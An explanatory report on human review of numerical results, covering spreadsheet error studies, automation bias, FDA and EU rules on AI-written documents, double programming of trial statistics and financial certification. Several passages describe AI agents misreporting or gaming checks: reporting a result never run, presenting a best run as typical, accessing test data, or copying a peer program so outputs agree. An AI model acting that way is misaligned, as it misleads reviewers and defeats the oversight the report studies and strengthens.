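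Many readers also didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Others had compared the treatment groups or thought about possible conclusions, which is how people normally read a paper. It would probably help to give checkers a list of every number in the document, with a space beside each one for its source, so that they have to do something for each number.

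### Spreadsheets, where the formulas are visible

People are better at finding errors in spreadsheets, perhaps because they can see the formula behind each number. Checking a spreadsheet is closer to rerunning an analysis than to peer review. For *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors in a workbook of payroll, office expenses and financial projections. They asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct any errors they found. The professionals took an average of 28 minutes and the students 36.

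| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Most of the professionals thought spelling mistakes irrelevant, so the low figures for clerical errors don't mean that such mistakes are hard to see. A checker might similarly ignore a wrong seed count or a vague label unless the instructions say that these count as errors.

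In one of the planted errors, a missing zero made a formula warn of overspending above 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, and those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first look. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't inspect it properly. Thirteen professionals are too few to show that expertise makes such errors harder to see, but their results show that it doesn't reliably protect against them.

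Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Among the professionals, 38% corrected this error, and another 46% noticed it but replaced it with a different mistake. A corrected number therefore needs its own check, preferably by someone who didn't make the correction.

People who inspected more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. A checker has to open a cell to find an error in it, but careful people probably both open more cells and correct more errors, so this doesn't prove that forcing someone to open every cell would raise their catch rate by the same amount.

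Speed and fatigue also affect how many errors people find. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), people who inspect software code find far fewer errors after about an hour, and they work best at no more than about 100 lines an hour. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives looser limits of two hours and 200 lines an hour, but also reports that faster inspection finds fewer errors. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), students in an experiment that Raymond Panko published in 1999 needed about 45 minutes to check a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas.

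### What a second checker adds

If one checker finds a share *c* of the errors, and different checkers' misses are unrelated, then *k* checkers together find

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

With a catch rate of 60%, two checkers would find 84% of the errors and three would find 94%.

Real checkers do worse than this. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes Panko's experiment, in which students first searched alone and then met in teams of three to pool their results and look for new errors. Bishop and McDaid's students only worked alone, but the researchers estimated what a team would have found by combining the results of every possible group of three.

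| Experiment | One student | Three students | Three students if their misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid | 58% | 81% | 93% |

The gap arises because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose half of the errors in a document are easy and half are hard, and each checker has a 90% chance of finding any easy error and a 30% chance of finding any hard one. One checker finds 60% of the errors on average. Three checkers together find nearly all of the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. Almost all the errors they miss are hard, so a fourth similar checker would add little.

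The checkers may not need to meet. Bishop and McDaid point out that the gain in Panko's teams came only from pooling errors that individuals had already found. Two checkers could therefore work separately and then combine their lists, which would also keep the first checker's ticks from influencing the second.

A second reader seems especially useful when each reader finds only a fraction of the errors. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015) had three scientists independently read 100 reports, half of them retracted. The three scientists and a senior colleague then agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% had been spotted by only one of the three scientists and 14% by all three. By these counts, one scientist found about 46% of the discrepancies on average, and two found about 72%. The true catch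 rates must be lower, because the total leaves out any discrepancy that all four missed.

The scientists spent a median of 23 minutes on each report, about as long as the 260 readers of the heart study. They did far better than those readers, perhaps because they had practised on earlier papers and knew which kinds of discrepancy to look for. But according to Times Higher Education, their own paper was published with a rounding error, a labelling error and an error in a graph, and an outside academic found all three almost immediately.

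Adding checkers doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty source. Suppose the script in the X-ray example saves the accuracy on the training images, 0.93, under the label "test accuracy". Ten people could compare the paper with the result file and all pass the number. It's better to give the second checker a different task. While one person compares the text with the files, the other can read the script or recalculate the result from the raw data, as statisticians do when they program a drug trial's analysis twice.

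### Automation bias

The people in these experiments were looking for other people's mistakes. Someone who checks an AI system's work may be more willing to accept its answer, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in several kinds of work, including medical diagnosis. Users may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system knows better than they do.

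In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task much like a release check. Participants saw tables from company reports, along with carbon dioxide emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether each figure was right. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures in advance, so they knew which were wrong.

The experiment randomly varied whether the first three of the ten suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether participants had to enter the correct value when they rejected a suggestion, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

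People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Checkers could be less tempted to approve numbers too readily if they only had to mark a wrong one "does not match" and someone else found the right value. This might increase false alarms, because rejecting a number would take almost no effort, but the person making the corrections would notice them.

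Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, surveyed a week before the task, predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did. Sceptics found more of the errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so other differences between sceptics and enthusiasts might explain part of the result. Even so, the person who chose the agent and is most enthusiastic about it is probably not the best person to check its numbers.

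The participants were members of the public working online for a small payment, with no stake in the emissions figures, so specialists checking their own organisation's filing may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it involved experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine with it used online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Three of the nine found bias among experts doing familiar work, but their evidence was much weaker. Thirteen studies is a small sample, and they can't separate the effect of expertise from that of caring about the result.

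The *International AI Safety Report* suggests giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs and making them think slowly and deliberately. In a release check, the checker could read the sentence with the number blanked out, find the value in the run record, write it down, and only then see the agent's number. This is slower than comparing two numbers side by side, so it probably makes sense only for the main results.

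### People checking the work of AI agents

No published trial appears to have tested a mandatory human check on the metrics that an AI agent reports. The closest experiment is in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). Its research agent saves a record of every step, and a separate "audit agent" can search the record, trace claims and rerun analyses on request.

The researchers planted errors in the system's work and had scientists review it. Some scientists had only the paper and its code, while others could also question the audit agent. Those with the agent identified 14 times as many valid errors, and the proportion of their findings that matched the planted errors was nine times as high.

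Large ratios can come from small numbers. The unaided reviewers' proportion was at most one ninth, or 11%, because no proportion can exceed 100%. Having the code doesn't guarantee a good result.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the people contributed, because the scientists might have simply passed on a good list of errors from the audit agent. In a separate test without people, an audit agent looked for claims that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 96.5%, which means it caught at least 93% of the corrupted claims. However, a corrupted claim should be easier to find than a flaw that the record and the paper share, because it contradicts something in the record.

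The audit agents found one serious problem that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had gained access to test data while developing a model. Because the system had saved every step, the researchers could identify the round where this happened, go back to an earlier state, block the access and repeat the affected work.

It is harder still to judge whether an agent's method is sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas produced diverging analyses of the same data. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error of method.

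But the reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were sound. Their agreement scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, so a score of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. If each reviewer had passed 69% of the analyses at random, two would still have agreed about 57% of the time, and a majority would have passed 77% of the analyses. One reviewer's verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular analysis is sound.

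An AI reviewer passed analyses from both personas at similar rates, so reviewing one analysis at a time would not reveal selective reporting.

Queen and colleagues mention tens of thousands of lines of code from a long project. At 100 lines an hour, inspecting 10,000 lines would take 100 hours, and nobody should inspect code for more than an hour or two at a time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that agents are speeding up the production of ideas much more than the work of validating them. Checkers therefore have to choose what to read, and the script that computes the main result is a sensible place to start.

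### Arithmetic tests: statcheck and GRIM

Programs can easily find some contradictions that human readers miss. Psychologists developed two well-known tests that need only the published paper. Statcheck recalculates p-values, and GRIM tests whether a reported average is possible.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For many standard tests, readers can calculate it from two other numbers in the same sentence, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size). If a paper reports "t(28) = 1.70, p = 0.03", Statcheck extracts the 28 and the 1.70, calculates a p-value of 0.10 and flags the mismatch. The mismatch matters because only the reported value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

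A person still has to check each result that Statcheck flags. If the researchers had used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, the correct value would be 0.05 instead of 0.10. Statcheck also works only on results in a standard format, so it can't check a bare accuracy score such as 0.87.

GRIM uses the fact that whole numbers can produce only certain averages. Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper gives a mean of 3.48. The total of their answers would have to be

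20 × 3.48 = 69.6

but whole-number answers can't add up to 69.6. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of 20 answers gives 3.48, even after rounding.

The number of people might be wrong instead of the mean. If 21 people had answered, a total of 73 would give a mean of 3.476, which rounds to 3.48. Only the original data can show what needs correcting.

The test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, possible means are 0.05 apart, so only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur. A wrong mean chosen at random would fail the test 80% of the time. With 50 answers it would fail half the time, and with 100 or more it would never fail. Averaging several questions for each person has the same effect as a larger sample. Twenty people who each answer five questions supply 100 answers, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

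The same reasoning applies to percentages. The heart study with 39 discrepancies reported 18.1% for a group of 200 patients. Each patient is 0.5% of the group, so 18.0% and 18.5% are possible but 18.1% isn't. In the X-ray example, a single run on 1,000 images can't have an accuracy of 0.8705, because that would mean 870.5 correct answers. But GRIM can't distinguish a true accuracy of 0.87 from a false one of 0.93, or the reverse, because both are possible with 1,000 images.

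Both tests take almost no effort, so they are worth running before a release check. Passing them is weak evidence that the figures are sound, though, because averages and p-values calculated correctly from fake data will also pass.

### Journals that rerun the analysis

Some journals also test whether the authors' code produces the published results. In 2015, the American Journal of Political Science began to publish quantitative papers only after an independent rerun by staff at the University of North Carolina's Odum Institute. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team checks the data and code behind papers in its journals. In France, academics founded cascad, an agency that reruns code for researchers and journals and issues certificates of reproducibility. It can also certify studies that use confidential data, which an ordinary referee couldn't obtain.

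The details differ, but a typical check has five steps:

1. The authors hand over their data, code and instructions after the journal has provisionally accepted the paper.
2. A checker confirms that the files are complete and that the instructions name the software versions.
3. The checker runs the code on a different computer.
4. The checker compares the output with the tables, figures and numbers in the paper.
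5. The authors correct any problems and resubmit the files, and the checker repeats the affected steps.

Rerunning code on a different computer is important because code often works for its author only with a file or setting that nobody remembered to include. Missing helper files, as in Meng and colleagues' audit, can make a rerun fail, so a failure doesn't show that a number is wrong.

An organisation that uses agents can do the same before submission, when mistakes are easier to correct. A colleague who didn't work on the project could start from a clean copy of the data and code and follow the written instructions without help from the original team. If the colleague gets stuck, an outside reviewer probably would too.

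### What each method finds and what it costs

Rerunning finds some errors that reading can't, but it also repeats many mistakes faithfully. The errors in the X-ray example show the difference:

| Error | Reading the paper | Rerunning the supplied code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the older model but reports 0.79 for it | Nothing looks wrong | No output contains the result |
| The abstract has 0.78 and the table has 0.87 | A careful reader may notice | The output shows which value is right |
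| The paper reports the best of five runs as typical | A reader may ask how many runs there were | The same starting settings give 0.87 again |
| 300 test images were also in the training data | An expert may find the score suspiciously high | The code gives 0.87 again |

Rerunning the model reveals the last two errors only if the checker changes something. Using new random settings would show that 0.87 was a lucky result. Testing the model on new images could expose the overlap, although reading the code that divides the images would be more direct. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers who saw only the papers also missed most such problems, so the difficulty isn't limited to human readers.

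Reading takes mostly human time. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A rerun also takes computer time, but a person may have very little to do while the code runs. Most of the human work is preparing the files, comparing the output with the text and finding out why something doesn't match. This can take minutes if the code produces the tables directly, or days if data are missing or the instructions are incomplete.

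If training a model takes weeks, a full rerun may be impractical. A checker can instead rerun only the final evaluation on the saved model, which would still catch a wrong test score but wouldn't show whether the model came from the training procedure in the paper. Checking that requires the training logs or a smaller version of the experiment.

It usually makes sense to rerun the analysis first. A script can then compare the new output with the draft and remove the simple mismatches, so the checker can focus on the code and the wording. The checker should still see the numbers that match, because an agent may have given a reproducible value the wrong description.

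## Drug regulation: FDA's demand for human review and the double programming of trial statistics

Drug companies already follow detailed rules about who must check and approve a document. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied one of these rules to documents that AI agents had written. To check trial results, companies instead have two programmers compute the same table separately.

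### The Purolea warning letter

FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), described insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The company had also released products without testing them for microbes.

Part of the letter deals with AI. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Nobody at the company had adequately reviewed them. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, for example on strength and purity, and a master production record gives the instructions for making each batch.

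The inspectors also found that the company had sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The owner replied that she hadn't known it was required because the AI agent never told her.

FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Purolea had stopped production by then. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, any output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit.

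The Purolea case concerns manufacturing records, not a trial result, an accuracy score or any other metric in a filing. It is also weak evidence of how often AI-written documents are wrong, because FDA did not list the errors in Purolea's documents and many of the plant's problems were unrelated to paperwork.

The case shows that a regulator can demand human review without a new law on AI, because the rule dates from the 1970s and applies regardless of who wrote the document. In the same set of rules, 21 CFR 211.186 requires one person to prepare and sign each master production record and a second person to check it independently. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls the letter the first in which FDA cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug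 manufacturing* (2026) did not take the letter as a sign that the agency opposes AI.

The missing process validation would have been hard to find by proofreading, because someone could have confirmed every sentence in the AI-written procedures and still not noticed a requirement that none of them mentioned. The reviewer needs a list of requirements drawn from the regulations without the agent's help. Someone reviewing a filing needs a similar list, drawn from the trial protocol, of every result the report must contain.

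### Can review shrink as a tool proves itself?

FDA told Purolea to have a person clear any output from an AI agent but did not define how thorough the review must be. A reviewer could read a document once or recalculate every number in it. Regulators, consultants and manufacturers disagree about how much review is enough and whether a well-tested tool needs less.

Much of the debate is about PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S is an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates. The draft covers AI in medicine manufacturing, so it would not govern trial statistics. It bars large language models and other generative AI from critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical uses, a qualified person must be responsible for making sure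 the output is suitable.

The draft is more flexible about models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. If a company has tested such a model less and relies on a human operator to make the final decision, it must keep records of the reviews and monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. The operator may have to check every output, depending on the risk and how much the company has tested the model.

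*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) calls this an inverse relationship: the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the people who check it. It also seems reasonable for a company that has tested a model thoroughly to check only a sample of its outputs.

The amount of testing this takes is easy to underestimate. Suppose a person checks 300 numbers from an agent and finds no errors. If the agent really got 1% of its numbers wrong, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be

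0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks without an error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. But a filing with 2,000 numbers could still contain 20 errors at a rate of 1%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error, which people rarely do. If the checker notices 60% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.7%.

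A tool's good record also applies only to that tool. Drapeau points out that a vendor may change a model on its own schedule, sometimes in ways the customer cannot see. He proposes approving a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and reassessing the approval when any of the three changes. *Into the Unknown* reports wide differences between agents, which supports this approach.

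Reviewers can also miss errors when they check every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations, meaning departures from the approved process. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the company later compared several months of ratings, they saw that one site, which did packaging, had never received a high rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". The packaging site's reports rarely contained those words, so the tool rated some serious deviations too low.

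A reviewer who sees one item at a time can't find this kind of error. For a set of trial tables, it would help if someone also compared the results side by side, for example to see whether one hospital recorded no side effects.

Some of the draft's testing rules would suit any reported metric. The company must approve the metrics and pass marks before the test starts, record how many times it used the test data, and justify leaving any test data out. An AI agent that tried many runs and reported the best one would have trouble meeting these conditions if it could not edit the records.

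Manufacturers have asked for looser limits. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) wants regulators to allow generative AI even in critical uses if companies evaluate it rigorously and justify it according to the risk. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* reports that the 2025 consultation suggested support for enabling such tools. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, EMA is reassessing the ban.

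The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA expected to finish the text by the end of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a draft, so the ban on generative AI may change.

Drapeau thinks a qualified person will have to make the final decision even if the ban ends. He admits that this person may be unable to see how the model reached its answer and may trust it too much. He proposes testing reviewers on specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This seems more useful than general training in the risks of AI because the company learns what share of these faults its own reviewers catch.

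It would also help with another clause of the draft, which requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the job now. Without that figure, neither side can show how much human review a tool needs.

### Two programmers and one specification

Numbers in a drug application go through a longer series of checks. Hospitals record data about each patient, and the company running the trial (the sponsor) turns the data into analysis files and then into tables. The tables go into a clinical study report, which is part of the application.

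Before anyone sees the results by treatment group, statisticians write an analysis plan. They or their colleagues then write a programming specification, which defines each variable and the contents of each table in detail. Double programming starts from this document:

1. The first programmer writes code that produces the table.
2. The second programmer writes separate code from the same specification, without looking at the first programmer's code.
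3. A comparison program checks the two outputs value by value.
4. If any values differ, the programmers find out why, correct the code or ask the statistician to clarify the specification, and run both programs again.

Sponsors often keep full double programming for the main results and use code review or spot checks for the rest.

In an invented trial, ten patients take a blood pressure drug for 12 weeks. Under the protocol, a patient is a responder if their blood pressure falls by at least 10 points, and anyone who leaves early is a non-responder. The person writing the specification overlooks the second rule and asks for "the percentage of patients with a week 12 reading whose blood pressure fell by at least 10 points". The first programmer makes a separate mistake, typing "more than 10" instead of "at least 10".

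| Patients | Fall in blood pressure | First programmer | Second programmer | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 to 18 points | Responders | Responders | Responders |
| 1 | Exactly 10 points | Non-responder | Responder | Responder |
| 2 | 3 and 6 points | Non-responders | Non-responders | Non-responders |
| 2 | No reading, left early | Left out | Left out | Non-responders |
| **Response rate** | | **5 of 8, 62.5%** | **6 of 8, 75%** | **6 of 10, 60%** |

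The first program gives 62.5% and the second gives 75%. The programmers trace the difference to the patient with a fall of exactly 10 points, and the first programmer corrects the code. Both programs now give 75%, and the table passes.

The correct figure is 60%. Both programmers followed the specification, so both left out the two patients who quit. Correcting the coding error moved the result further from 60%. In a real trial, leaving out patients who quit could favour the drug, for instance if side effects made more patients leave the drug group than the placebo group.

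Someone could have caught the mistake with a plan check, by comparing the specification with the protocol before programming began. Double programming is a run check, and it also ends before anyone writes the report, so a sponsor still needs a release check to confirm that a figure of 75% in the table is copied and described correctly in the text.

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on clinical trials, makes the sponsor responsible for suitable, documented quality control of statistical programming and analysis, and for keeping every transformation of the data traceable. It doesn't require double programming or a named person to check each number. A sponsor could use an AI agent in this work but would remain responsible for the result. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, adopted the guideline's main text in January 2025. The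 text took effect in the European Union that July, and FDA published it as guidance in September.

### When both programmers use the same AI model

Double programming works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each programmer gets 20 of 1,000 tables wrong, or 2%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of tables that both get wrong is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.4 tables in 1,000. Even then, the comparison would miss the error only if both wrong tables contained the same values.

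Now suppose both programmers have the same AI model write their code, and the model again gets 2% of the tables wrong. For 30% of those tables, it misreads the specification the same way every time. The two programmers' versions would then match for six of the 20 wrong tables, so at least 15 times as many errors would pass the comparison as before. The 30% is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for trial programming.

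Human programmers' errors aren't fully independent either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

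Choosing a second model from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. The questions were multiple choice, so some wrong answers would match by chance. Code can go wrong in many more ways, so two faulty tables might match less often.

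An agent could also remove the independence of the two programs without anyone noticing. If it can open the first programmer's folder, it may copy the code or adjust its own until the outputs agree, so the agent writing the second program should have no access to the first program or its results. Draft Annex 22 has a comparable rule for test data. If a company can't keep its staff separate, someone who may have seen the test data can train the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

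For the main results, the safest approach is probably for one of the two programmers to work without AI. That programmer could also work from the protocol and the analysis plan instead of the programming specification. In the blood pressure example, the second programmer would then have reported 60%, and the comparison would have exposed the faulty specification. This takes longer, because the two programs will also differ wherever the plan doesn't specify a detail. For less important tables, two agents with different models may be enough, as long as the sponsor records which model and version wrote each program.

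FDA's review may not be fully independent of these tools. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes Elsa, a large language model that helps the agency's staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports. If a reviewer relies on a summary from a model similar to the one that wrote the application, both models could miss the same problem. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

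### Checking trial data against medical records

Two correct programs will still give a wrong result if the data are wrong. Sponsors traditionally guard against this with source data verification. A monitor, usually an employee or contractor of the sponsor, compares the values in the trial database with the original records at the hospital. If the medical record gives a blood pressure of 142 and the database has 124, the monitor asks the hospital to correct the database.

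Source data verification takes a lot of time and corrects few values. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) includes an analysis of 1,168 trials. Staff changed 3.7% of the values after first entering them, but source data verification led to changes in only 1.1% of all values. At that rate, a monitor would check about 90 values for each correction.

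The corrections may also make little difference to a trial's main result. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (2012), Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues analysed the same trial with and without full verification. The hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rates in the two treatment groups, was 1.18 both times.

But verification did change one result, the odds ratio between the treatments for tumour response, which was 2.45 without verification and 1.67 with it. Tumour response depends partly on how doctors interpret scans. One trial can't show how common such changes are, but it suggests that monitors should spend more of their time on outcomes that require judgment. ICH E6(R3) allows this, since it lets sponsors concentrate their monitoring on the data and processes that matter most.

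Numbers from AI agents need a fuller check than hospital data. Sampling makes sense for hospital data because about 99% of the values need no correction from the monitor. In the agents' papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, more than a quarter of the reported results were unsupported. An organisation could move to sampling later, once its own records show a much lower error rate.

Source data verification also covers a different part of the process. The monitor confirms that staff copied a value correctly from the medical record into the database, but doesn't check how it is later analyzed. The comparison won't reveal errors in the medical record itself.

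### FDA's draft guidance on AI in applications

FDA has proposed a way to judge AI models whose output supports an application. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies when a model produces information or data on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company would follow seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
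2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone determines which patients need close monitoring for a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. If other evidence also supports the decision, the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

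The draft does not require a person to approve each output. A human check could still reduce how much evidence the company needs about the model, because the decision would no longer depend on the model alone. Needing less evidence would presumably be reasonable if a second programmer had reproduced the table without AI. It would be harder to justify if someone had only read the finished table and signed it.

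The draft guidance's scope leaves a gap for agents that write reports. According to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft excludes drug discovery and some uses that only make operations more efficient. FDA's examples of such uses include drafting an application, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A company might therefore treat an agent that writes the study report as a writing tool and skip the seven steps. But an agent that puts the placebo group's result in the drug group's row does affect the reliability of the results, so companies would be wise to check such reports as if the guidance applied.

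None of this is binding yet. FDA's page labels the document a draft and "Not for implementation", and in July 2026 the US health department's website still listed it as a draft. The agency does not appear to have published a final version since. Bilodeau reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, which makes the pace of further work uncertain, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a priority. A search for a final version may also need the term "super intelligence", which FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

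Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) warns that submitting false AI-generated data to FDA without independent verification could count as a material misrepresentation, even if nobody meant to deceive. The law firm describes the backstop across the various rules as review by a qualified person who can independently assess whether the output is accurate and complete. This is a law firm's advice to clients, not a court ruling, but it agrees with FDA's position in the Purolea letter that the company is responsible for what its AI tools produce.

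### Tests of AI-written reports

There is little published evidence on how accurate AI-written regulatory documents are. One of the more detailed tests is *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a system called AutoIND to draft summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two applications to begin trials in people. The first set of summaries drew on 61 reports totaling 18,870 pages.

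AutoIND produced the drafts in 3.7 hours for the first application and 2.6 hours for the second, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand. An experienced assessor scored their quality at 69.6% and 77.9%. The assessor found no critical errors (misstatements or omissions that could change how a regulator interprets the studies). The main weaknesses were in clarity, conciseness and emphasis.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only two applications. The 100-hour figure came from writers' estimates, and the system's developer took part in the study. The assessor found no critical errors but may have missed some, since nobody planted known errors to see how many the assessor would catch.

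Some of the 96 hours saved could be spent on a thorough release check. If the summaries for one application contained 500 numbers and each took three minutes to trace, the check would take 25 hours. The company would still save about 70 hours, even if a draft written by hand needed no checking. The risk is that managers count all 96 hours as a saving and leave no time for the check.

Evidence on trial tables is even scarcer, and no published study seems to have planted errors in AI-written tables and counted how many double programming found. A sponsor could run such a test on a finished trial whose tables two human programmers have already agreed on. AI agents would write the same tables from the original specification, and a person would classify every difference. If the sponsor used several models, the test would also show how often two of them make the same mistake. The sponsor could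 also add a few deliberate errors to the specification to see whether any of the agents, or the people supervising them, check it against the protocol.

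## Company accounts: signed certification of reported figures

The FDA wants an authorised person to clear what an AI agent writes for a drug maker, but US law is more specific about who must answer for a public company's accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Several other people should have checked the figures before they sign.

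### From an invoice to the annual report

Suppose a manufacturer's annual report gives its operating costs as $79.6 million. A figure like this normally passes through seven stages, some of which overlap:

1. Staff or software enter each invoice in an accounting system, which feeds the general ledger, the company's master record of transactions.
2. An accountant reconciles the ledger, which means comparing it with a separate record, such as a bank or supplier statement, and explaining any difference.
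3. A preparer makes the year-end adjustments and puts the totals into a draft of the report.
4. A reviewer compares the totals with what the company expected to spend.
5. A disclosure committee, usually senior people from finance, legal and other departments, reads the whole draft. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommends such a committee but does not require one.
6. An outside auditor tests the figures and, at larger companies, also gives an opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting.
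7. The chief executive and finance chief certify the report, and the company files it.

The preparer and the reviewer should be different people, because someone who misunderstood an invoice while preparing the figures will probably misunderstand it again while reviewing them. Small companies often lack the staff for this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes auditors who never tested whether one person at a company could prepare and post a ledger entry without approval. The same problem arises when an AI agent prepares an entry, posts it and then reports that the accounts balance.

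The executives make two certifications. Under section 302 of the Act, they state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement (one that would matter to a reasonable investor). They also state that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. Section 906 requires a shorter statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who knowingly makes a false section 906 statement can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and up to 20 years if the false certification was wilful.

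### What auditors ask of a manager's review

Accountants call the fourth stage a management review control. The reviewer compares recorded amounts with expected ones, such as budgeted amounts or last year's figures, and investigates significant differences.

The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201* requires auditors to test whether a control could catch a material error and whether it operates as designed. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how this applies to management reviews. In its example, a company has four branches, each with its own financial controller. Each month, the controllers compare their branch's expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigate differences above a threshold set by the finance chief, and discuss the results with the finance chief.

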